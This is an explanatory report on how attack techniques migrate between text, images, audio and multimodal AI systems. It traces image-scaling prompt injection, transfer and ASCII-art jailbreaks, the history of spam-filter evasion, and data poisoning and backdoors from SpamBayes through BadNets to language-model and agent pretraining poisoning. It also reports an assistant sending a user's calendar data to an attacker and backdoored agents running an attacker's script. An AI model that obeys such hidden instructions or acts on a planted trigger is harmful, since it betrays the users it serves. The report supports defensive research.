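# How attack techniques move between text, images, audio and multimodal AI systems, and what defenders can do in advance

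## What it means for an attack to move between kinds of input

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. The attacks range from spam worded to get past a filter to web pages that contain hidden instructions for AI assistants. Many appear first for one kind of input, or modality, such as text, and later for another, such as images or sound. For example, in *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) made pictures that look like a sheep to a person but turn into a wolf when software shrinks them for an image classifier (a model that assigns a label to a picture). In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits used the same shrinking step to pass hidden written instructions to AI assistants, one of which then sent a user's calendar data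 to an attacker's email address.

### Four meanings of "moving"

People say an attack has "moved" in at least four different situations, and a defender who confuses them will prepare for the wrong one.

An attacker may rebuild a method for a new modality. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who had written a strong attack on image classifiers, did this for speech recognition. They adjusted a recording little by little until the system transcribed it as a phrase they had chosen. This is migration in the strict sense, because only the know-how carries over and the attacker has to make every attack file afresh. The scaling case is a less clear example, since the technique was applied to images in both 2019 and 2025. The attack that changed modality was prompt injection, which places instructions in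 content that a model then follows as if its user had given them. Prompt injection began as a text attack, and the scaling trick let attackers hide the instructions in images.

Transfer is a narrower term, meaning that one finished attack input works, unchanged, against a model it was not built for. The modality stays the same. For example, attackers have used models whose internals they could see to compute odd-looking strings of text, and the same strings then got commercial chatbots to answer requests they would normally refuse. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), transfer seems to work partly because different models learn overlapping boundaries between their categories.

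A request can also fail in one form and succeed in another. NIST describes a chatbot that blocked a forbidden word in plain English but supplied the harmful information when the word was drawn with keyboard characters. This is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. It is a borderline case of moving between kinds of input, because the computer still receives the drawing as text. Speech would be a clearer change of modality, but in the VoiceJailbreak attack that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the researchers also wrapped their requests to GPT models in a fictional story, and any success may owe as much to the story as to the voice. To show that the modality matters, a tester has to keep the wording the same and change only the kind of input.

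Displacement happens when attackers switch to another route after a defender closes the first. In 2022 Microsoft began to block macros (small programs inside Office documents) by default in files from the internet, and malware senders switched to disk images and shortcut files, which already existed. Displacement depends on what attackers want and which routes remain open, while migration also depends on whether a technique can work in the new setting. Transfer is poor evidence about either. For example, a string of text may fool a second chatbot, but we can't infer much from that about when its method will reach audio.

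### How text, pixels and sound become numbers

A model computes only with numbers, so its input must first be converted into numbers. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each number's embedding, a long list of values it learned in training. A digital image is stored as a grid of pixels, usually with three values from 0 to 255 per pixel for the brightness of red, green and blue. Digital audio is stored as a sequence of measurements of a sound wave, commonly 16,000 per second for speech.

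Pixel values and audio samples are quantities, so a small change in the number makes a small change in the image or sound. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, but the steps between them are so fine that a red of 201 is almost exactly a red of 200. An attacker can therefore change every pixel in a photograph, or every sample in a recording, by an amount too small for a person to notice. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because a token's number is only a label and token 4,001 may have nothing to do with token 4,000. The attacker must swap, add or delete whole characters or words, and a reader may see the change, or the change may ruin the meaning.

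The altered input is usually written as x + δ, where x is the original input and δ is the change. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives the limit on the change as ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ε is a small budget and p determines what it measures. With p = ∞, the budget caps the largest change to any single value, so every pixel may shift a little. With p = 0, it caps how many values change but not by how much, which is closer to editing a sentence. Anyone adapting an image attack to text therefore has to redefine a "small" change before working on the attack itself.

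Computer programs allow even less alteration, because a malicious file must still work afterward. NIST cites two studies that found the same obstacle in attacks on network-security systems. Methods developed for images and other continuous data could not be used unchanged, because they produced inputs that could not exist as real traffic.

### What a gradient tells an attacker

During training, a quantity called the loss measures how wrong the model's output is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each number in the input, showing whether the loss would rise or fall, and how fast, if that number increased slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust the model, but an attacker who can compute them adjusts the input instead.

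The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct answer, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient. Each pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The method works because these small changes add up. Many image classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which in three colours makes 150,528 values. If each change adds a ten-thousandth of a point to the score of a wrong label, together they add about 15 points, yet a person looking at the picture sees no difference. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and pulls the input back inside the budget after each one. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising it for the correct one. Either way, the result is an adversarial example, an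 input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong.

In text, the gradient points towards a spot between tokens where no word exists, but it is still useful as a hint. HotFlip, an early attack of this kind in the survey by Kapoor and colleagues, used gradients to find the characters that mattered most to a prediction and then changed them.

Many attacks use no gradients, including the keyboard-character drawing and an instruction written in white letters on a white page.

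### What the attacker can see, and when the attack happens

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's internals and so can compute gradients exactly. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, but can still work out an attack. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and seeing how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and hope the attack transfers to the target. Many real cases fall between white-box and black-box, such as when the attacker knows a model's design but not its parameters.

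Researchers study white-box attacks largely to find out how a system holds up against the strongest possible attacker. A white-box success in a new modality therefore shows that a weakness exists there, but not that an outsider could exploit it. Many of the first papers on a modality leave that question open.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker plants harmful examples in the model's training data. Evasion happens in use, when the attacker alters an input to a finished model. Jailbreaks and prompt injections also happen at this stage. A backdoor attack involves both stages, because the attacker plants a hidden behaviour during training and later switches it on with a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. The stage affects how easily a technique can spread, since an attack in use requires only the ability to submit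 an input, while poisoning requires a way into somebody's training data.

### How a language model takes in pictures and sound

Jain and colleagues break a multimodal model into three steps. An encoder for each modality turns its input into vectors (lists of numbers), a fusion step combines the vectors from all the encoders, and a decoder produces the output from the result. In a typical vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, the image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and returns a vector for each. A connecting layer then reshapes those vectors to the size of word embeddings, and the language model processes picture and words as one sequence. In other designs, each modality affects how the model weighs the other. An omni-model is a single model trained end to end on several modalities.

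This arrangement lets old attacks work against new systems. Developers often reuse an encoder already trained on images or audio alone, and its weaknesses come with it. Adversarial examples made for ordinary image classifiers can fool the same kind of encoder inside a chatbot, as Jain and colleagues point out, and the error then affects everything downstream.

Image inputs also let an attacker steer a chatbot's answer with small, continuous changes, which text does not allow. The attacker can compute gradients from the answer back through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels, then use them to adjust the image. Other attacks may need no mathematics, because a model that can read a street sign in a photograph or understand a spoken question may also follow an instruction written in an image or spoken in a recording.

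Some weaknesses lie outside the model. Xiao and colleagues stressed that the scaling attack happens before the model receives any input, so the model's design hardly matters. This helps explain why the attack still worked on models that came after the classifiers of 2019. Other preprocessing steps may be vulnerable in the same way. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, discussed audio transformations as another such weakness.

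### Three dates for one migration

Three dates are worth recording when a technique migrates: the first paper showing it in the new modality, the first demonstration on a product people use, and the first criminal use. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, grades techniques in much the same way. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" once it works in a research setting, "demonstrated" once testers show it against a realistic system, and "realized" once a real attacker uses it in an incident. ATLAS users can now filter the catalogue by these grades (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026).

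An attack can be introduced and tested on commercial products at the same time. Xiao and colleagues introduced their image-scaling attack in a paper that also tested it on commercial services from Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The version for AI assistants was also demonstrated on products when it appeared in August 2025, and Trail of Bits reported no criminal use.

Hidden instructions in ordinary web text have progressed further, though their third date depends on what counts as use. In *Fooling AI Agents* (December 2025), Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page with hidden text that told AI advertisement reviewers to approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case of such a page fooling a deployed reviewer. In April 2026 Google reported that it had searched a large archive of the public web and found pranks, attempts to influence search results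 and a few crude attempts to steal data. Its researchers concluded that attackers had not yet used the published methods at scale, although malicious cases had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Later reports point more clearly to crime. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack by August. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes phishing emails from October, found by the firm Barracuda, that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The third date is December 2025 at the latest if an attempt is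 enough, but none of these findings settles the date if a confirmed victim is required.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 15,300 hidden instructions across 1.2 billion web addresses, but many came from site owners who wanted to protect their content or detect bots, so a count of hidden instructions doesn't settle the question either.

Years can separate the dates, partly because the target has to exist. In 2019 no widely used assistant could look at a picture and then send an email. The target also has to be worth the effort, and Google attributes the lag largely to this, since such attacks used to be difficult and a hijacked AI system often could not carry out the attacker's orders reliably. Criminals may also have an easier method. Researchers whose work NIST cites identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial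 phishing detector could not classify with confidence, and the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing anything. A technique from the literature may therefore never acquire a third date, even where evasion is common.

The dates also depend on who was looking. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues compared in detail, 58 involved images or video and only 9 involved audio, so a late first paper on audio may only mean that few people had tried. Criminal use is even harder to date, because investigators can record only what they detect. Google's search, for example, left out most social media, where people had already seen prompt injections. A first sighting therefore shows only that the use had begun by that date.

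## Spam moves from text into images and PDF files, 2002–2013

By the early 2000s, senders of junk e-mail were working around filters that learn from examples. The programmer Paul Graham argued in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that the filters would still win, because spammers had got past every other barrier but could not avoid delivering a message, which software could learn to recognise. On his own mail, his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked nothing legitimate. By January 2007, a third or more of all spam carried its message in a picture, so a filter like his had no words from that message to count.

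### How a word-based filter scores a message

Graham collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and his program counted how often each word appeared in each set. It used the counts to calculate, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam. "Madam" got 0.99, because it never appeared in his legitimate mail, and "shortest" got about 0.05. He counted every appearance in legitimate mail twice, because losing a real message is much worse than reading a spam message.

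When a new message arrives, the program takes the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P(spam) = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

If the result is above 0.9, the program treats the message as spam. This is called a Bayesian filter because the formula comes from Bayes' rule. Researchers call the method naive Bayes because it treats each word as separate evidence, even though words such as "special" and "offers" tend to appear together.

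The arithmetic is easier with odds. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, so a message whose only telling words are "madam" and "promotion", both at 0.99, has odds of 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9999. If the spammer adds "shortest" and "mandatory", each at 0.047, each word divides the odds by about 20. That leaves 24 to 1, or 0.96, and the filter still catches the message. Adding "standardization", at 0.073, lowers the odds to 1.9 to 1, or 0.66, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. All five words come from one real spam in Graham's appendix. That spam scored 0.9027 on all fifteen of its words, so one more innocent word of the same kind would have let it through.

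Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. Each word then has a weight, positive if it is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and the filter compares the total with a threshold. In a good-word attack, a spammer who can't remove the words with positive weights can add enough words with negative weights to bring the total below the threshold.

Graham thought the attack would be hard to carry out because innocent words differ from person to person. One spam got through his filter, only because it happened to mention several programming languages and the surname of a friend. These differences protect users less when a mail provider trains one filter for all of them, since the same innocent words then work on everybody.

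### Attacks on learned filters, studied on spam first

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam that gets through and loses 1 point for each word added, so the spammer can add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. The researchers tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list that included 481 spams. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of them when the spammer changed nothing, and all 481 when the spammer could add words.

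They then built a filter that accounts for the tampering. For each message, it works out which spams a well-informed spammer could have turned into that message, and adds their probabilities when estimating how likely the message is to be spam. This filter missed 93 spams. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

The test favored the defender, though, because the simulated spammer knew everything about the old filter but nothing about the new one. When both sides kept adapting in the word-adding game, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The filter began treating words the spammer overused as suspicious, so the spammer dropped them, and the filter then treated them as innocent again.

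Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, considered spammers who don't know the filter's weights. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages, then measured how many words a spammer would have to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so many spams already contained them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best lists, it took 112 words against the naive Bayes filter and 149 against the maximum-entropy filter.

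A spammer who could send test messages to an account behind the filter needed only 29 words to beat naive Bayes and 9 to beat the maximum-entropy filter, though finding them took more than 60,000 test messages. The maximum-entropy filter was easier to beat this way even though it had missed 31% less ordinary spam than naive Bayes. Accuracy on everyday mail was therefore a poor guide to how well a filter would resist an attack.

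Retraining worked. After Lowd and Meek added disguised spams to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. They knew of no other remedy, and it depends on the defender retraining faster than spammers can find new words. (Retraining also gives spammers a chance to poison the filter through the mail it learns from.)

A companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), proved that an attacker who can only send test messages can get as close as desired to the smallest change that gets a message past the filter, if the filter adds up weighted inputs and those inputs are continuous quantities, as pixel values approximately are. For yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a word is present, the paper guaranteed only a disguise with at most twice as many changes as necessary. On the Hotmail filters, the method never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum.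 By the time research on image classifiers took up the same problem in earnest, after 2013, spam researchers already had a formal model of the attacker, a black-box attack and a tested defence.

### Pictures instead of words

*The rise and rise of image-based spam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes how spammers moved from text to pictures. The first entry in Graham-Cumming's catalogue of spammers' tricks, from January 2003, was a message that contained only a picture. Users of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, had been discussing optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the text in an image, since 2002. Both the attack and the obvious defence were therefore known roughly three years before image spam became a serious problem.

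Spammers first hosted the pictures on websites, and the e-mail contained only a link from which the mail program loaded them. Mail programs such as Thunderbird and Outlook Express then began to block remote images by default, so spammers attached the pictures to the messages. Image spam was still only about 1% of all spam in June 2005, according to the e-mail security company IronPort.

The main change in the following year was that image spam became cheaper to produce. Internet News' *Image-based Spam on the Rise* (2006) reports that new software, sold on underground markets, could produce millions of images an hour, each slightly different. This defeated fingerprinting, in which a filter computes a short code from a known spam image and blocks any file with the same code, because changing a few pixels changes the code. Spammers also had plenty of machines to send from, since more than 80%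 of spam came from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control.

OCR plug-ins for SpamAssassin appeared in early 2006. At about that time, spammers were already drawing random lines across their text and speckling the background. They also cut pictures into pieces that the mail program reassembled on screen. Some tried lettering so odd that people could barely read it, but that soon died out, presumably because it didn't produce sales. Animated images appeared in August, with a few frames of random noise flashing by before and after the advertisement. Filters could find the advertisement by picking the frame that stayed up longest. Spammers then split the text between two frames so that neither was readable alone, and the plug-in's developers responded by merging the frames before reading them.

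*Fighting image spam* (Edge, 2006) describes how spammers and filter developers responded to each other. The FuzzyOCR plug-in searched the text extracted from images for suspicious words. It tolerated misspellings because spammers had carried their old spelling tricks over from text to images. When spammers put faint "snow" behind the letters, the developers added a step that removed small specks before extracting the text. A simpler plug-in measured only the image's size. Edge concluded that spammers were testing their messages on SpamAssassin before sending them, as in the attack Lowd and Meek had simulated the year before.

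Spammers shifted to a route that already existed, which is displacement, while their misspellings and random filler migrated from text to images.

In *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) correctly predicted that spammers would defeat OCR with uneven backgrounds or distorted text, but wrongly thought this was not an immediate concern. They submitted the paper in March 2006, and Graham-Cumming dates the first random lines to about two months earlier. In July 2006, a product manager at IronPort predicted the timing more accurately. He expected spam to rise for another three to nine months, until filters for the new kinds arrived, and image spam peaked about six months later.

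The figures below are security companies' own counts, reported by Internet News, iTnews' *No slowing growth of image spam in 2006*, The Register's *Spammers dump images, switch to PDF files* and IBM.

| Period | Images as a share of all spam | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | 1% | IronPort |
| October 2005 | 5% | IronPort |
| Start of 2006 | 30% | McAfee |
| June 2006 | 12% | IronPort |
| June 2006 | 15% | CipherTrust |
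| End of 2006 | 65% | McAfee |
| Winter 2006/07 | over 40% | IBM |
| January 2007 | 33% | IronPort |
| July 2007 | about 15% | Security firms cited by The Register |

The companies agree that image spam rose quickly and then collapsed, but they disagree on how much there was. McAfee's figure for the start of 2006 is more than twice IronPort's for the middle of that year. Sources also differ on IronPort's figure for June 2006, which Graham-Cumming gives as 16%.

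### PDF files, and a return in 2013

By spring 2007, filters that analysed attached images were reaching the market. Patrizio (2007) reports in *Spammers Find New Ways Around Filters* that some spammers responded by going back to pictures on websites, now hosted on the free service ImageShack. The new filters examined only attached files, so spammers could leave out the lines and speckles and make the pictures easy to read. Blocking every link to ImageShack would also have blocked a lot of ordinary mail.

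Some large companies refused all mail with attached images. In about mid-June, spammers began sending PDF files instead. Businesses could not refuse these as easily because they used PDFs for their own documents.

In July 2007 the security firm MessageLabs estimated that PDF files carried about 30% of all spam, while Symantec put the share at 2% to 7% and McAfee at 2.6%. Each firm counts the mail that reaches its own customers and spam traps, and a single large campaign may send far more mail to one firm's customers than to another's, which could explain some of the gap. Image spam had fallen from around 60% to 15% in half a year, and MessageLabs' estimate would mean that PDFs had replaced most of what was lost. McAfee's figure is too small to account for much of that fall, so if it is correct, something else must explain the rest.

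A forecast of spammers' next move based on these figures could have been right about the format and month but wrong by a factor of eleven about the amount of spam. An error that large matters to a company deciding whether to pay for PDF scanning. Symantec's Doug Bowers also doubted that people would open the attachments, and thought PDF spam might not last if they didn't.

According to IBM, image spam had almost stopped by the summer of 2007, though it returned briefly in October 2008 and April 2009, reaching about 13% of spam each time. On 5 December 2013 it returned in large volumes, advertising medical products. The new campaigns were cruder than the old ones. Spammers reused the same image file for six days on average, so a simple fingerprint would have caught the repeats. They also repeated the good-word attack, putting faint text, often from Wikipedia, below the picture to mislead Bayesian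 filters. IBM guessed that the spammers expected filters to be unprepared after almost five years. If so, it is worth keeping defences against a technique even after it seems to have disappeared.

### Does OCR only bring back the text problem?

Paul Judge, chief technical officer of the security company Secure Computing, objected in iTnews' *Why is my spam in colour?* that even if OCR reads the picture perfectly, the defender is back to filtering text, with all the misspellings and innocent words that spammers had used before. He preferred to fingerprint messages and images.

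Extracting the text from images still helped, because word filters handled text fairly well. Fumera and colleagues tested a text classifier, trained only on ordinary e-mail text, on spam with attached images. On their own collection, with false alarms held to about 1%, the classifier missed 37% of these spams when it used only the subject and body, and 19% when it used only the words from the image. On a larger public collection, the miss rate fell less, from 30% to 23%.

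OCR errors hardly affected the results. When the researchers typed out the words in the images by hand, the filter performed about the same. It occasionally did slightly worse, because some financial terms in the spam also appeared in legitimate mail, and the OCR software had garbled them. But most of the images were clean ones from before spammers began trying to defeat OCR. None of the legitimate messages had images attached, so the test could not show how often the method would block a harmless screenshot or scanned article.

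Judge's objection is stronger against OCR itself, which gave spammers something new to attack, much as image scaling later did for attackers of AI systems. OCR also takes a lot of computation to run on every message, though FuzzyOCR's developer wrote in a comment on Edge's article that recognising repeated images first removed up to 40% of image spam before OCR was needed.

The same developer pointed out that spammers can distort an advertisement only so far, because it has to attract people and sells less the more it is distorted. Distortion can also help a filter identify spam. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007), in *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information*, proposed looking for signs of it, such as broken or merged letters, instead of trying to read the text. Judge noted that heavily disguised images stood out from those in legitimate mail. Looking for distortion doesn't help against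 clean images, but OCR can read those, so the two methods work well together.

Later filters differed on whether to use OCR. *DeepCapture* (2020) classifies the image directly, partly because OCR takes more computation and has trouble with unusual lettering. *VBSF* (2025) uses OCR on ordinary e-mail as well as image spam. It renders the whole message as the recipient would see it, then reads the text from that picture, which leaves out words hidden in the message's code. OCR's drawbacks matter less here because rendering the message removes tricks that a text filter would have had to handle.

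### What reduced the harm

Content filters and wholesale blocking probably ended the first wave of image spam, since it fell from as much as two-thirds of all spam to almost none within months of appearing. But a format's share of spam is weak evidence of how much spam people received or how much money they lost to it.

Defences based on the sender's reputation raised the cost of sending spam but did not stop it. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) describes how lists of known spam-sending addresses, and the closing of mail servers that anyone could use, pushed spammers towards botnets and webmail accounts.

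Levchenko and colleagues then looked for the part of the business that would be hardest to replace. Over three months in 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam and made more than 100 purchases from sites selling drugs, imitation luxury goods and software. One sale began when a botnet sent an e-mail containing a picture of pills and their prices. The shop's web server was in Brazil, the payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills came from India.

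One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised web domains, but spammers could buy new ones for under a dollar each. New web hosting was also cheap. But just three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks and required a bank willing to accept the risk.

This makes payments the most promising place to intervene, but the study only estimated, and did not test, what would happen if banks cut off these sellers. Cutting off card payments would also have done little against the image spam of 2006, which mainly promoted cheap shares. Victims bought those shares through ordinary brokers, and the spammers profited when the price rose.

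## Data poisoning moves from spam filters to images to language models, 2008–2025

A spam filter that retrains on new mail lets spammers write part of its training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) used this to ruin SpamBayes, a free Bayesian filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Researchers later adapted this kind of data poisoning to image classifiers, speech recognisers, language models and robots.

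### Ruining a filter through its training mail

The attacker sends e-mails packed with ordinary words. They really are unwanted, so they enter the training data as spam, and at the next retraining the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. SpamBayes scores each word w like this:

score(w) = (share of spam containing w) / (share of spam containing w + share of legitimate mail containing w)

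Suppose the training data holds 5,000 spam e-mails and 5,000 legitimate ones, and "agenda" appears in 5 of the spam e-mails and 50 of the legitimate ones, giving it a spam score of 0.09. If the attacker adds 101 spam e-mails containing the word, its score rises to 0.68. (SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value.) Each added e-mail can contain tens of thousands of words, so the same 101 e-mails can raise the scores of all of them.

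In the experiment, 101 attack e-mails made up 1% of the training messages. When each contained 90,000 words common in online discussion groups, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the attack's size because these e-mails were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original training mail.

A second attack was meant to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent 300 e-mails containing words the message was likely to use. Guessing 30% of the words correctly was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the target messages.

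Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects any message that makes the results much worse. In a small trial, it rejected every dictionary-style attack e-mail without rejecting any ordinary spam. It could not detect attack e-mails aimed at a single message, because they affected how the filter treated mail that had not yet arrived. Defenders face the same difficulty with backdoors.

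### A bright pixel and a sticky note

When poisoning ruins a spam filter, its owner soon notices. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) instead planted a backdoor, which is much harder to notice.

BadNets began with a network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and relabelled the copies as a digit of their choice. A network trained on the mixture learned to read digits and also learned that a bright corner pixel meant the chosen digit. Its error rate on normal images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, but it misread more than 99.9% of the images with the bright pixel.

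The same method worked on road signs. With a sticker the size of a sticky note as the trigger, the network classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing it as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on normal signs was 87% to 90%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90% for a clean network. The researchers found groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present. They also put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

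The attacker in *BadNets* has more power than a spammer because he trains the network, either as a contractor or as the publisher of a model that others download and adapt. Adapting the model did not remove the backdoor. After the researchers retrained the last layers on Swedish traffic signs, accuracy was 75% on normal images and 62% on images with the trigger.

### Triggers made of words and sounds

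Backdoors reached speech and text within about six months. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, February 2018) applied one method to five networks, including a speech recogniser and a classifier of the attitude expressed in a sentence. The attacker took a finished model, computed a small input that strongly activated a few chosen neurons, and retrained the later layers so that those neurons led to the attacker's chosen answer. For speech, the trigger was a short piece of vocal noise that made the model recognise a spoken "five" as "seven". The attacker did not need the original training data, but somebody had to download the altered model.

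Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, planted a backdoor in a text classifier by changing only its training data. Unlike an image, a film review has no fixed corner for a trigger, and a stray symbol would look odd to a reader, so they used a whole sentence, "I watched this 3D movie last weekend". They inserted it at random places in negative reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. Poisoning 1% of the training set, about 100 reviews, gave a success rate of around 95%. Because the position varied during training, the attacker could later put the sentence wherever it read naturally.

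*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) used rare strings such as "cf" as triggers, and the backdoor survived when the victim trained the model further for a new task. In 2021 Fanchao Qi and colleagues used sentence structure as the trigger in one paper and writing style in another, according to the review of earlier work in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Because a style runs through the whole text, it is harder for a defender to find and delete than a strange word.

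In audio, attackers can use a trigger that people can't hear. Koffas and Conti (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, used ultrasound, poisoned less than 1% of the training data and reached a 100% success rate. They also triggered the backdoor in an Android app by playing the sound aloud. But at the usual 16,000 samples per second, a recording cannot represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz, so an ultrasonic trigger needs a system that records at a higher rate.

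*You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes later audio triggers, including birdsong and footsteps. A filter that keeps only speech can remove these sounds, so some attackers moved the trigger into the speech itself, for example by using the acoustics of the room.

### Poison on the open web

All of these attackers needed access to somebody's training set or model. Developers of large models removed much of that obstacle by collecting their data from the public web. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later downloaders receive from it. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that this attack was practical. An attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60, according to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).

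Language models seemed safer from poisoning because of their size. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of writing, and it grows as larger models are trained on more text.

Souly and colleagues tested that assumption in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, using proportionally more text for larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

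The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot, training it further on a smaller set of examples. They taught it to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

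The SpamBayes formula suggests why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share of the training data. If a word appears only in spam, its score depends only on how many spam messages contain it, regardless of how much legitimate mail is in the training data. A language model is far more complicated, but clean text that never contains the trigger also provides no direct evidence against the planted rule. General damage is different because the clean data covers the same things as the poison and can offset it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that the loss of overall quality rises roughly as a power of the poisoned share.

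Gibberish is a nuisance and one of the easiest behaviours to plant. Souly and colleagues also measured it before post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller test, their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training.

### Do 250 documents suffice for anything worse?

In 2026 two studies tried to plant harmful actions in agents, which are models that can use tools and run commands. *SilentCall* poisoned the fine-tuning data of a 4-billion-parameter model so that it would make hidden tool calls. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues, poisoned only the web text used for pretraining, then put the models through clean post-training and checked whether the finished agents would download and run an attacker's script.

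| Study | Planted behaviour | Amount that failed | Amount that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, before post-training | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool call, after fine-tuning | Fewer than 750 examples | Usually about 1,000 examples or more |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a script, after clean post-training | 250 documents | About 500,000 documents |

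*SilentCall* supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters, since attacks with fewer than 750 failed even when those examples made up almost half of the data. But its threshold is several times higher than 250.

Hu and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that an attack needs the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. They planted 50,000 documents with a rare-string trigger in the training text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then tested the finished agents 32 times on each prompt. The agents ran the script at least once on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts, respectively. Neither the number of documents nor their share of the text predicts that pattern. But each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs elsewhere in the study varied widely.

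The study's strongest attack poisoned 0.1% of the text. Its trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, so the victim could set it off without the attacker's help. The largest agent ran the script at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts. In single attempts, it ran the script about half the time. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in the style of a manual or change log reached the 93% rate, while imitation chat transcripts that demonstrated the rule reached 3%. Plain prose is also harder for a developer to filter out.

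Getting the documents into the training data is another hurdle. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up there. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

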